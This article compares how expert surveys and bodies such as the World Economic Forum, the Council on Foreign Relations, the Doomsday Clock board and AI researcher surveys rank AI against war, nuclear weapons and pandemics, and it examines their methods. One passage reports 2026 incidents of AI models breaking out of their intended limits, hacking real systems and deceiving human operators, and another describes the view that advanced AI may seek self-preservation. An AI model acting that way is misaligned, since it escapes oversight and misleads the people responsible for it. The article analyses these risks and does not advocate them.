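| Report and measure | AI | Armed conflict | Weapons of mass destruction | Infectious disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, likelihood | No separate item | Below 10th | Below 10th | Below 10th |
| 2020, impact | No separate item | Below 10th | 2nd | 10th |
| 2024, severity over two years | 29th | 5th | 31st | – |
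| 2024, severity over ten years | 6th | 15th | 26th | – |
| 2025, crisis of the year | 13th | 1st | 21st | 24th |
| 2025, severity over two years | 31st | 3rd | 23rd | 27th |
| 2025, severity over ten years | 6th | 12th | 19th | – |
| 2026, crisis of the year | 8th | 2nd | 22nd | 26th |
| 2026, severity over two years | 30th | 5th | 28th | 27th |
| 2026, severity over ten years | 5th | 12th | 20th | 22nd |

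The Forum changed the survey several times, and some of the changes make it impossible to read straight down a column.

- In 2020, respondents gave separate scores for likelihood and impact over the next ten years. The list had a general item for adverse technological advances, which did not reach the top ten on either measure.
- The 2021 report was the first to sort risks by when respondents expected them to become a critical threat, according to Marsh, an insurance broker whose parent company was a partner on the reports.
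- In 2023, AI was one of six examples in the definition of "adverse outcomes of frontier technologies". The others were brain-computer interfaces, biotechnology, geo-engineering, quantum computing and the metaverse.
- In 2024, AI had its own item. The World Economic Forum (2024) reported that it ranked 29th for severity over two years.
- In 2025, the Forum changed the question about the crisis of the year. Respondents had previously chosen up to five risks from a separate list of 20, and now chose one from the main list of 33. As the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) explains, the Forum also renamed the conflict item and merged terrorism into it.
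- In 2026, the only change that the Forum announced to the list was a new name for the item on cyberattacks.

The survey did not rank AI on its own before 2024, so AI's sixth place that year was not a rise. The older technology item cannot stand in for an earlier AI rank, because respondents in 2023 had to score AI and the metaverse together. In 2024, the item for other frontier technologies, which no longer included AI, ranked 24th over ten years, far below AI.

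AI's severity ranks have hardly moved since 2024. In the 2024, 2025 and 2026 reports, it ranked 29th, 31st and 30th over the next two years, and sixth, sixth and fifth over the next ten. The surveys ran between September 2023 and September 2025, when AI was progressing rapidly and people were discussing it heavily in public. In 2025 the World Economic Forum warned against complacency about AI because the panel had ranked it so low for the next two years.

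AI's clearest increase is in the picks for crisis of the year. In 2025 it placed 13th with at most 2% of the picks, since the tenth-placed risk had 2%. In 2026 AI had 4%. The question was the same in both years, so this is fair evidence that more of the Forum's contacts expected an AI crisis soon, although they were still a small minority.

### What happened when cybercrime moved

A change in definition can move an item many places, as happened with crime and illicit economic activity. In the 2025 report, the Forum moved cybercrime into that item from the one on cyberattacks. Crime rose from 28th to 11th in the two-year ranking and from 31st to 15th in the ten-year ranking. The 2026 report included cybercrime in cyber insecurity again, and crime fell to 23rd and 29th.

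World events may have contributed, but the timing suggests that the change in definition caused most of crime's movement in the rankings. The Forum describes the basic concept of each risk as "broadly consistent" from year to year, yet moving one subject between two items seems to have shifted crime by a dozen places or more in each direction. Giving AI its own item was a larger change, so comparing rankings from before and after it would reveal little about opinion.

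The changes to the conflict item may have had a similar effect. The item now covers civil wars, coups, terrorism and genocide as well as wars between countries. Its rise from fifth to third in the 2025 report's two-year ranking could reflect greater fear of war, the addition of terrorism, or both. Its jump from eighth to first in the ranking of crises for the current year is even harder to interpret, because the Forum also changed how respondents chose a crisis in that edition.

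### Who answers

The Forum recruits respondents through its own network and does not draw a random sample. Of those who answered for the 2026 report, 38% worked in business, 24% in academia, 13% in civil society, 10% in government and 10% in international organisations. Europe and North America accounted for 56% of respondents, and sub-Saharan Africa for 6%. Every response has equal weight, so business people had about four times as much influence on the overall ranking as government officials.

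The published profile of respondents covers employer, region, age and gender, but does not show how many were experts on AI, nuclear weapons or disease. Most respondents probably had to score dozens of subjects outside their own field, from ecosystem collapse to asset bubbles. They may know little about how an AI system could escape control or how a nuclear crisis might escalate.

A broad panel has an advantage in comparing dangers. AI researchers may overrate or underrate their own field, and people attended the Oxford conference because they were interested in extreme risks. The Forum's respondents have no single subject in common, but they have similar positions in society and probably follow much of the same news, so their errors may not cancel out.

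The panel also changes. The 2025 report used 909 responses and the 2026 report used 1,302. The Forum does not present the two groups as the same people, so small changes in rank may reflect new respondents rather than changed opinions. A different mix of people could easily account for AI's move from 31st to 30th over two years.

A second survey by the Forum shows how much the question and panel affect the ranking. In the spring of 2025 the Forum asked more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies to choose the five biggest threats to their own country over the next two years. AI came first in three countries, including Germany, and was among the top five in 20. The main panel, which scored harm to the whole world, ranked AI 30th, also over two years.

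### How closely the ranks follow the news

Several large changes in rank followed events that dominated the news. According to the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024 Executive Summary* (2024), its panel answered in September 2023, just before the Hamas attack on Israel and the war in Gaza. When the next panel answered a year later, the weapons item rose eight places in the two-year ranking and seven in the ten-year ranking. The Forum acknowledged that current wars made it "nearly impossible not to think about such events" when choosing the crisis of 2025.

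Trade disputes had become more prominent by the time of the survey for the 2026 report. In its ranking of risks over the next two years, geoeconomic confrontation rose eight places to first, while the weapons item fell five places. No nuclear-armed state had given up its weapons in the meantime. The weapons item may have fallen partly because economic risks overtook it. Inflation's two-year rank changed even more, falling from seventh in 2024 to 29th in 2025, then rising to 21st in 2026.

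A war in Europe or the Middle East can raise the chance of a larger one, so it makes sense for a panel to respond to one. One year's events are a weaker reason for large changes in ten-year ranks. In a review of 20 years of its reports, the World Economic Forum linked a rise in conflict's ten-year rank between 2014 and 2015 to the escalation of the war in Syria. It also found that ranks for long-term technological risks had been among the most volatile, partly because the Forum kept changing which technologies were on the list.

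### Pandemics before 2020, and war before 2025

The Forum published its 2020 report in January, as COVID-19 was beginning to spread. Infectious diseases ranked tenth by impact and did not appear in the top ten by likelihood. The report did warn that progress against pandemics was at risk, in a passage quoted in *The World Economic Forum on Pandemic Alert* by GARP, a professional association for risk managers. But the report also said that non-communicable conditions, such as heart disease, had replaced infections as the leading cause of death.

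A year later, infectious diseases ranked first by impact, Down To Earth reported in *Infectious diseases bigger global threat than climate change* (2021). By then COVID-19 had killed more than two million people. In the 2026 report, infectious diseases ranked 27th over two years and 22nd over ten. Those rankings use a different scale and list of risks from the 2020 report, but there is no sign in them that the pandemic left this panel with a lasting concern about the next one.

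The 2020 ranking was not exactly wrong, since respondents were considering a ten-year period and could leave pandemics out of the ten likeliest risks without ruling one out. One pandemic is also too little evidence to judge a list of this length. But a government that had prepared only for those ten risks would have worked on extreme weather, cyberattacks and asset bubbles, and not on a pandemic. Infectious disease rose to first place too late to help that government prepare.

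The record on war is also mixed. In its 2025 report, the World Economic Forum wrote that armed conflict, by then the top choice for crisis of the year, had been "overlooked" as a leading two-year risk two years earlier. That ranking was published in January 2023, nearly a year after Russia invaded Ukraine, so the panel's rankings do not simply follow the news.

The survey has done better on extreme weather, which respondents ranked as the most likely risk in 2020 and have placed among the top six ten-year risks since 2014. But floods, storms and heatwaves happen every year, so predicting more of them takes little foresight. Predicting a danger with no precedent, such as loss of control of AI, is much harder.

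AI's ranks will be difficult to check, even in hindsight. Respondents for the 2024 report ranked AI 29th for severity over a two-year period that has now ended. Checking that rank would require comparing the harm AI did in those two years with the harm from 32 or so other risks, including inequality and censorship, and the Forum has no agreed unit for measuring it. No outcome would prove an average score of 3.50 on a seven-point scale right or wrong, whereas a forecaster who gives a 5% chance of a defined event can build up a record over many questions.

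## Foreign-policy and nuclear specialists: the Council on Foreign Relations survey and the Doomsday Clock

Two American organisations rely on people who study war or weapons for a living, whereas the World Economic Forum uses a broad panel. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, surveys foreign-policy experts each year about the conflicts that most threaten the United States. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine that scientists from the wartime atomic bomb project helped found in 1945, sets the Doomsday Clock. Both have mostly treated AI as something that makes other risks worse.

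### How the Council sorts conflicts into tiers

The Council's Preventive Priorities Survey rates "contingencies", specific events that could happen in the next twelve months. For *Preventive Priorities Survey 2026*, Stares (2025) and his team collected suggestions on social media in October 2025, and the Council's regional experts helped cut these to thirty that seemed both plausible in 2026 and harmful to American interests. In November the team sent the list to about 15,000 officials, foreign-policy experts and academics, and about 620 (4%) replied.

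Respondents rated each contingency as high, moderate or low on two scales:

- **Likelihood:** "high" means that the event is at least probable, "moderate" that it has an even chance, and "low" that it is improbable or highly unlikely.
- **Impact on US interests:** "high" means a direct threat to the American homeland, a treaty ally or a vital interest, which would probably lead to a US military response. "Moderate" covers indirect threats to the homeland and events in strategically important countries that are not treaty allies. "Low" covers countries of limited strategic importance, even if many people there would suffer.

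The two ratings together determine the tier. In 2026 every contingency with high impact and at least an even chance was in Tier I, the top priority. Tier II contained unlikely events with high impact, likely events with low impact, and events that were moderate on both scales. Here are some of the results:

| Contingency in 2026 | Likelihood | Impact on US interests | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensified war between Russia and Ukraine | High | High | I |
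| AI-enabled cyberattack on US critical infrastructure | Moderate | High | I |
| Severe crisis over Taiwan | Moderate | High | I |
| Armed clashes between Russia and NATO members | Moderate | High | I |
| Armed confrontation over North Korean nuclear tests | Moderate | High | I |
| Armed confrontation in the South China Sea | Low | High | II |
| Renewed conflict between India and Pakistan | Moderate | Moderate | II |
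| Escalation of Sudan's civil war | High | Low | II |

Respondents rated each event's impact on the United States, not its harm to the whole world. They considered the escalation in Sudan the most likely of the thirty events, but its low impact on the United States kept it out of Tier I. India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, yet a conflict between them ranks below a cyberattack on American infrastructure.

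The likelihood scale is also coarse. It has no level between "even chance" and "improbable", so a respondent who put the chance of a clash between Russia and NATO at 25% had to round up or down. Respondents rated 28 of the 30 contingencies as having at least an even chance, which, taken literally, means they expected 14 or more to happen within a year.

### AI inside a cyberattack

AI appears in only one of the thirty contingencies, as a tool a government or another group uses in a cyberattack. That contingency has the same ratings as a Taiwan crisis, a clash between Russia and NATO, and a confrontation over North Korea. "High impact" covers everything from a long power cut to a war between nuclear powers, so the matching ratings don't mean the experts thought AI was as dangerous as a war with Russia.

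The cyberattack would probably be in Tier I even without AI. According to the notes on the 2019 edition on the Council on Foreign Relations' *Preventive Priorities Survey* page, cyberattacks on the United States had consistently been a top-tier concern. None of the page's summaries of the 2017 to 2026 editions mentions AI. By 2026 the description of the cyberattack included AI, but Stares does not list it among the six new contingencies or the eight that his team had significantly revised, and he describes its rank as comparable to the year before. An attack that must involve AI is less likely than an attack of any kind, so if respondents read the wording closely, adding AI should have slightly lowered the likelihood they gave.

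The conflicts listed alongside it have changed more. A clash between Russia and NATO was among the main concerns in the 2017 edition, was absent from the 2025 list, and returned in 2026 after Russian provocations against NATO members. North Korea was the top concern for 2021, later dropped out of Tier I, and returned to it in 2026. In 2019 the only Tier I contingency involving China was a confrontation in the South China Sea. By 2026 that had fallen to Tier II, and a contingency involving Taiwan was in Tier I.

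The survey's rules largely explain why AI has no entry of its own. Stares leaves out broad trends such as global warming and "technological developments" because he considers them too hard to judge over a single year. He also leaves out public health crises, so the survey provides no comparison between AI and pandemics either. Respondents could suggest further concerns, but the six that Stares published are all possible armed conflicts, from the Arctic to the Balkans. AI's absence from those six is only weak evidence that respondents were unconcerned about it, since the question was about conflict. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Takeaways From CFR's 2026 Conflict Risk Assessment* does not discuss AI at all.

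### One clock for every danger

The Bulletin's Science and Security Board, a group of specialists in nuclear risk, climate change and disruptive technologies, sets the Doomsday Clock each January. It consults a Board of Sponsors, which included eight Nobel laureates in 2026. Midnight represents a global catastrophe, but the board sets no minimum number of deaths and no time frame. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is still three minutes to midnight* (2016) says the board calls nuclear weapons and climate change existential because they threaten "the very existence of civilization", which is a looser test than extinction.

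The board publishes a single time and an essay explaining it. It does not rank the dangers or estimate their probabilities, so a reader can't work out how much each contributed to the time. Anders Sandberg, who helped run the 2008 Oxford survey, complained in 2016 that the Clock mixed a "grab bag of threats" and that this could lead to paralysis.

The board has moved the hands seven times since the start of 2015, always towards midnight.

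| Year | New setting | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3 minutes | Climate change and the modernisation of nuclear arsenals |
| 2017 | 2½ minutes | Nuclear weapons, climate change, and Donald Trump's statements on both |
| 2018 | 2 minutes | Nuclear tensions, especially over North Korea, and climate change |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | The collapse of nuclear arms control, and climate change |
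| 2023 | 90 seconds | Mainly Russia's invasion of Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Nuclear, climate and biological dangers, with AI among several disruptive technologies |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | A failure of leadership on nuclear war, climate change, biotechnology and AI |

AI has never been the main reason for moving the Clock, though the board has given it more attention over time. In 2015, City AM's *Humanity "three minutes to midnight" on the Doomsday clock* mentioned AI only as a further concern, alongside cyberattacks. The 2016 essay named it as a possible source of global risk, "particularly for use in robotic weapons". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is two and a half minutes to midnight* (2017) warned that autonomous machines could become an existential threat "in coming decades" without good regulation, though its main example was still a weapon that kills without human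 supervision. *A new abnormal* (2019) continued to count only two existential threats, nuclear weapons and climate change.

The board's emphasis changed with the rise of chatbots. In *A moment of historic danger* (2024), it called advances in generative AI the year's most significant development in disruptive technology. It noted that some respected experts feared an existential risk, while others thought this fear speculative and a distraction from harms AI was already causing. The board called the question "highly contested" and left the Clock at 90 seconds to midnight.

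By 2026, AI appeared in the opening paragraph of *It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, in a list of "apocalyptic dangers" with nuclear war, climate change and the misuse of biotechnology. The board still described it as a "potential threat". The Bulletin's press release, which CNDP India reposted, included AI among the "major factors" in the new setting. Some news coverage gave AI more prominence than the board had. PBS's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks closer to midnight amid threats from AI, climate change* (2026) put AI first and nuclear war last in its headline.

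The board has had the same task every year, so its growing attention to AI is better evidence of a change in opinion than a comparison of two different surveys would be. But its membership changes, and nobody can say how much of the clock's five-second change from 2024 to 2026 was due to AI.

### Why they see AI as an amplifier

The Bulletin's board explained its reasoning most clearly in 2024, when it argued that software can cause physical harm only if it is connected to something that acts on the physical world. If someone connected ChatGPT to a nuclear launch button, the board wrote, "the existential threat would be from nuclear weapons, not AI". The board accepted that bad human decisions to put AI in control of important physical systems could endanger humanity.

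Nuclear command is the most direct example. In its 2026 essay on disruptive technologies, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that the head of US Strategic Command expected a human always to make the final decision on using nuclear weapons, but thought AI might become part of the systems that advise on it. Leaving the final decision to a human would not remove the danger Denise Garcia described of a launch prompted by a false alarm, because the human's belief that an attack was under way could have come from the AI system.

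Disinformation is a less direct danger. According to the 2017 statement, a Pakistani minister responded to a fabricated news story about Israel by publicly reminding people that his country had nuclear weapons. Fabricating that story did not require AI, but convincing fakes have since become much easier to make. In *Closer than ever* (2025), the board called false information a "threat multiplier" and warned that AI was making it easier to spread and harder to detect. The board also thought AI had increased the risk that terrorists or governments could design biological weapons for which no countermeasures exist.

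Concentrating on harms that could happen soon makes sense for a survey about the next twelve months, or a clock that the board resets every January. Armies already use AI to select targets, as the board noted of the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, and specialists have studied for decades how false alarms and misunderstandings can lead to war. These specialists can therefore judge some of the dangers without predicting how a superintelligence would behave. Governments also know what they could do about them, such as keeping humans in charge of nuclear launches.

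Another possible reason these specialists see AI as an amplifier is that they know war best. An expert on deterrence can explain how a faulty warning might start a nuclear war but may have no particular insight into whether an AI system would develop goals of its own. The Council's results can't show what its respondents think about that question, because its rules exclude technology as a separate item.

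### What security specialists answer when the question is AI

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, put the question more directly to 111 national security specialists, 87% of whom had worked for the US government. It collected their answers between 30 April and 15 July 2026, and *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

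Respondents ranked the threats that advanced AI posed to national security. Misuse by adversaries was in the top three for 72% of them, automated disinformation for 51%, and people gradually giving up control to AI systems for only 39%. These results fit the view of AI as an amplifier, as does the finding that 54% expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China.

The respondents were much more concerned about loss of control when they had to give it a probability. Their median estimate was a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, which suggests very little agreement. But 96% said that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

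A third question makes the 33% harder to interpret. It asked about an AI catastrophe, which the Institute for Security and Technology's summary of *AI and the Future of National Security* defines as one that kills at least ten million people, about an eightieth of the threshold for a global catastrophe. Only 40% of respondents gave this at least a 5% chance, so the median estimate must have been below 5%, even though Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give the deadline as 2050. Most of these specialists apparently thought AI could escape human control without killing on that scale. Some may have imagined a single rogue program, and others humanity permanently losing power.

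The panel is also unusual because more than 93% of its members had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the project. The survey did not ask for comparable odds on nuclear war or pandemics, so it cannot show how AI would rank against them.

### The case for a danger of its own

People who consider AI a separate danger can accept that software needs some way to act on the world. A hostile general also needs weapons to destroy a city, yet nobody concludes that only the weapons are dangerous. If an AI system started a war or released a virus in pursuit of its own goals, removing the AI would have prevented the disaster, so it would be odd to count the deaths only under war or disease.

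The board's argument also depends on the assumption that people decide what AI can access. In July and August 2026, after the Institute for Security and Technology finished collecting answers, several organisations disclosed incidents in which AI models had broken out of their intended limits and acted against real computer systems. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the incidents showed that models could carry out a hack from start to finish and deceive human operators. These incidents are still a long way from killing millions of people, but they weaken the assumption that an AI system can use only the equipment people deliberately give it.

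Irreversible disempowerment, which was central to Ord's case, is even harder to describe as an amplified version of another danger, since it might happen without a nuclear war or a pandemic. A list that counts AI only through its effect on those dangers leaves this outcome out.

In 2026 the board called mirror life, a laboratory-made form of life whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones, "a potentially existential threat to all life on Earth", although nobody had yet created it. A lack of precedent therefore doesn't explain why the board is more cautious in what it says about AI. It may be more cautious because the path from a capable AI system to human extinction is much more disputed, while biologists can describe how mirror bacteria would spread and kill.

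The two views lead to different precautions. The board's four recommendations in 2026 included talks on military AI, particularly in nuclear command, and cooperation to stop people using AI to create biological threats. These two measures would make sense if AI amplifies other threats, but they would not limit the development of a system that might act against human intentions in some other way.

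How much the disagreement matters also depends on the size of the disaster. In 2015 the Global Challenges Foundation put the odds of a nuclear war that kills about two billion people at 5%, and of one with an infinite impact at 0.005%. If AI raised both odds by half, it would add 2.5 percentage points to the first and 0.0025 to the second. Suppose AI also had a separate 1% chance of causing either outcome by itself. At two billion deaths, AI would then add more risk through nuclear war than by itself. For an infinite impact, it would add 400 times as much risk by itself as through nuclear war.

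## Surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2026

Many comparisons between AI and older dangers take their figure for AI from surveys of AI researchers. The best known survey found a median probability of 5% for human extinction or something similarly bad. Most of these surveys have no questions about nuclear war or pandemics, so a ranking needs figures from other sources, which may not be directly comparable. Ord's 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, for example, is one person's estimate for a century, whereas the 5% is the median of a group's forecasts with no end date.

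AI researchers know how the systems work and how quickly they have improved, but they have no particular skill in forecasting.

### The AI Impacts series

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run the longest series of these surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, directed all four. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 results. A journal version with the same title (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) also covers 2022 and makes comparisons with 2016.

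The main question asks respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divide 100% among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". These are the results for the worst of the five:

| Round | Who received invitations | Replies | Response rate | Median | Mean |
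|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML | 352 | 21% | 5% | – |
| June–August 2022 | Half of the authors at the same two conferences | 738 | About 17% | 5% | 14% |
| October 2023 | Authors at five conferences and one journal | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 9% |

The answers are conditional forecasts. A respondent who gives a 5% chance of disaster if the machines exist, and a 50% chance that they ever will, puts the overall chance of a disaster from them at 2.5%.

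OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the second and third rounds. The median probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome did not change between those rounds, but the mean fell, and the share who gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Their forecasts of AI progress changed considerably. In 2022 they gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, and in 2023 they gave it the same chance of arriving by 2047. These results are compatible because the question about outcomes assumes that high-level machine intelligence will exist and does not depend on when it arrives.

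The wider invitation in 2023 probably does not explain the fall in the mean, since Grace and colleagues found that authors from the two original conferences had similar opinions to the rest. Because the wording was the same and the panels were comparable, the fall is fair evidence that AI researchers did not become more worried about extremely bad outcomes in the year after ChatGPT's release.

However, the median could miss such a change because so many people answered exactly 5%. On the survey's direct questions about extinction, even the answer at the 45th percentile was 5%, so opinion could shift noticeably in either direction without moving the median.

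Other answers changed more, mostly before ChatGPT's release. The median chance of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and stayed there. The share of respondents who wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023.

A different team put a similar question to NeurIPS and ICML authors in 2019. Grace and colleagues report that 524 of the 2,652 people invited took part, and that their median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. The median is therefore less stable across surveys than the 5% in the AI Impacts series alone would suggest.

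AI Impacts does not appear to have published the results of the 2024 round. Grace described them as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025, and the wording was unchanged in June 2026. The published series therefore ends in October 2023, but newer projects, such as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, now survey experts repeatedly.

### How much the wording matters

Each respondent also received one of three direct questions, chosen at random. The basic version asked for the probability that "future AI advances" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another version specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, and a third added a time limit.

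| Version | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | Not asked | Not asked | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high in both years. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so the contradiction is between the groups' answers, not within any one person's. Unpacking bias is a plausible explanation, since the loss-of-control version named a specific route to disaster.

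In 2023 the mean for the basic version was 16%, more than three times the median of 5%. Someone who wanted to make AI look dangerous could accurately report the 16%, or a figure of 19% from the same survey, instead of the 5%.

The form of the answer may also matter. In 2023, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome was 9% when respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, but the mean was 16.2% when they gave a single probability for extinction or disempowerment. The five-outcome question would be expected to produce the higher figure, because an extremely bad outcome is a slightly broader category and the question assumes that very capable machines will exist. Respondents may have given the worst outcome a lower probability because they had to leave room for four others.

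The forecasts of AI progress show a similar inconsistency. Grace and colleagues asked the 2023 panel when machines would be able to do every task and when they would be able to do every occupation. The panel gave even odds by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain except by the way people responded to the two descriptions.

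Karger and colleagues found the most extreme wording effect in a 2023 study that asked college graduates about the risk of extinction from AI. Some first saw the odds of other rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of graduates who answered in the usual way. If AI researchers reacted similarly, their 5% estimate would be almost meaningless.

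Grace replies that researchers have observed this effect only once. She also points out that someone who meant 0.0001% but felt obliged to give a whole number would probably write 0 or 1. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject, she adds, gave figures similar to or slightly higher than those of the others. These points make it unlikely that most people who answered 5% meant one in a million, but they give little reason to prefer 5% to 2% or 10%.

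### The charge of bias

Newspapers reported the 2023 results in January 2024 as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* then collected objections to the survey from researchers, some of whom had been invited to take it.

AI Impacts has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity's existence, and critics suspected that this had influenced the survey. Other objections concerned who took part. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. She had ignored her own invitation, and suggested that junior researchers and people keen to be heard would be more likely to reply.

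Grace addresses most of this in detail in the *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts offered each participant $50 so that people with no special interest would also reply. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end of the survey, so few people can have quit in protest at the extinction questions. Only 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

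Respondents who had thought "very little" or only "a little" about AI's effects also gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. The headline figure therefore does not depend on a group of worried people with a strong interest in the subject.

The results may still overstate researchers' concern if those who were less worried were more likely to decline. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective. AI Impacts estimates that around 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Even if everyone who left would have put the chance below 5%, that share would fall only to about 49%, and the median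 would be just below 5%.

A much larger group never opened the survey, and nobody knows what they think. AI Impacts compared the respondents with this group on characteristics such as gender and place of study. Women replied less often than men and expected less extreme outcomes, whether good or bad. People who took their first degree in Asia also replied less often, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. These differences partly offset each other, and neither seems large enough to have produced the 5%.

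Grace has a weaker answer to the complaint that the questions are vague, because she gives good reasons to ask them but these don't make the answers precise. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Dietterich doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risk carefully. Grace told Scientific American that at least one survey should ask whether researchers consider existential risk a concern, and she argues in the *FAQ* that governments have to act on guesses about the future anyway.

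Grace also acknowledges that nobody can tell how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. The direct questions combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, and some respondents mentioned other outcomes in written comments. The newspapers' phrase "wipe out humanity" was therefore wrong, or at least unsupported. The figure is closer to an estimate of existential catastrophe, so it does not belong in a table that gives the chance of extinction from nuclear war.

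### "Nuclear-level catastrophe"

In 2022 a different survey did compare AI with nuclear war. Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at conferences on computational linguistics, the field that studies how computers process language. Of the 6,323 researchers in the target population, 327 responded, or about 5%.

One statement called it plausible that "decisions made by AI or machine learning systems" could lead, within this century, to a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Grace and colleagues report that 36% of respondents agreed and 64% disagreed.

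The statement compares how severe the two disasters would be but leaves out how likely they are. A researcher who gave an AI catastrophe a 1% chance and nuclear war a 20% chance could agree with it, because many people would call a 1% chance plausible. A researcher who reversed those numbers could agree too. The 36% figure therefore doesn't help determine which danger should rank first.

"Decisions made by AI" is also a broad category. It includes both a superintelligence that takes control of the world and a military system that launches missiles because of a false alarm. The second catastrophe would also be a nuclear war.

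The result became widely known in April 2023, when chatbots were prominent in the news. Improve the News' *Survey*, for example, had the headline "36% of Researchers Fear 'Nuclear Level' AI Catastrophe", and Fortune (2023) also used "nuclear-level catastrophe" in a headline. The first headline presented a judgement that something was plausible as a fear, described specialists in one branch of AI as "researchers" in general, and left out the majority who disagreed. "Nuclear level" keeps the idea that the comparison was about severity, but a reader could easily take it to mean that AI was as great a risk as nuclear war.

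### The 3% who worry most about extinction

A larger survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. Only about 3% gave existential risk as their main worry, which seems at first to contradict the AI Impacts results. This appears to be the survey behind Nature's report in April 2026 that 3% of AI researchers named extinction as their top worry.

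O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, invited 99,516 authors of recent AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. They collected the answers in June and July 2024, so the figure was almost two years old when Nature's report appeared. The team gives a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts puts the rate at 4%, which is close to the share whose responses the team used.

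Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and the effect on jobs at 7.1%. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to regard AI as a "normal" technology, whose dangers come mainly from how people use it.

The 3% and the 5% measure different things. A researcher who thinks AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and a 95% chance of flooding the internet with false information could reasonably name false information as the bigger worry. Another who gives extinction only a 1% chance could still name it, because it would be so much worse. Respondents to the question about worries can combine likelihood and severity however they like, as can those who score severity for the World Economic Forum.

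The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. The team had separate categories for "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%), which overlap with existential catastrophe. Adding them would raise the total to 8.4%, or somewhat less if some answers belonged to more than one category. Some respondents who named malicious use may have been thinking of engineered pandemics, while others were probably thinking of fraud.

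Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team's own account for general readers, answers its title with "Our survey suggests not". That goes further than the data, because asking people for their greatest worry cannot show that they are unconcerned about everything else. Nor does a 5% median show that extinction is what they worry about most.

Like the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, AI Impacts' 2023 survey suggests that AI researchers worry more about what people will do with AI than about losing control of it. 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% thought the same about dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. When Grace and colleagues ranked eleven scenarios by the share of respondents who felt extreme concern, a catastrophe caused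 by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals came seventh.

### Why researchers disagree

Medians don't show how widely opinions vary. In 2023 the middle half of the answers to AI Impacts' basic question about extinction covered a range of 19 percentage points. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field investigated the reasons for such differences. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and received 111 responses.

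Field found that beliefs about AI tended to fall into two groups. People who saw AI as a controllable tool were more likely to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others had overstated the risk of catastrophe. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The Bulletin's argument that software is dangerous only when people connect it to something dangerous is close to the first view, and Ord's case for AI as a separate danger is close to the second.

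Many respondents did not fit neatly into either group. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence was too far away to be worth worrying about, so at least 19% agreed with both. The two views can be consistent, because less advanced AI could also cause a catastrophe.

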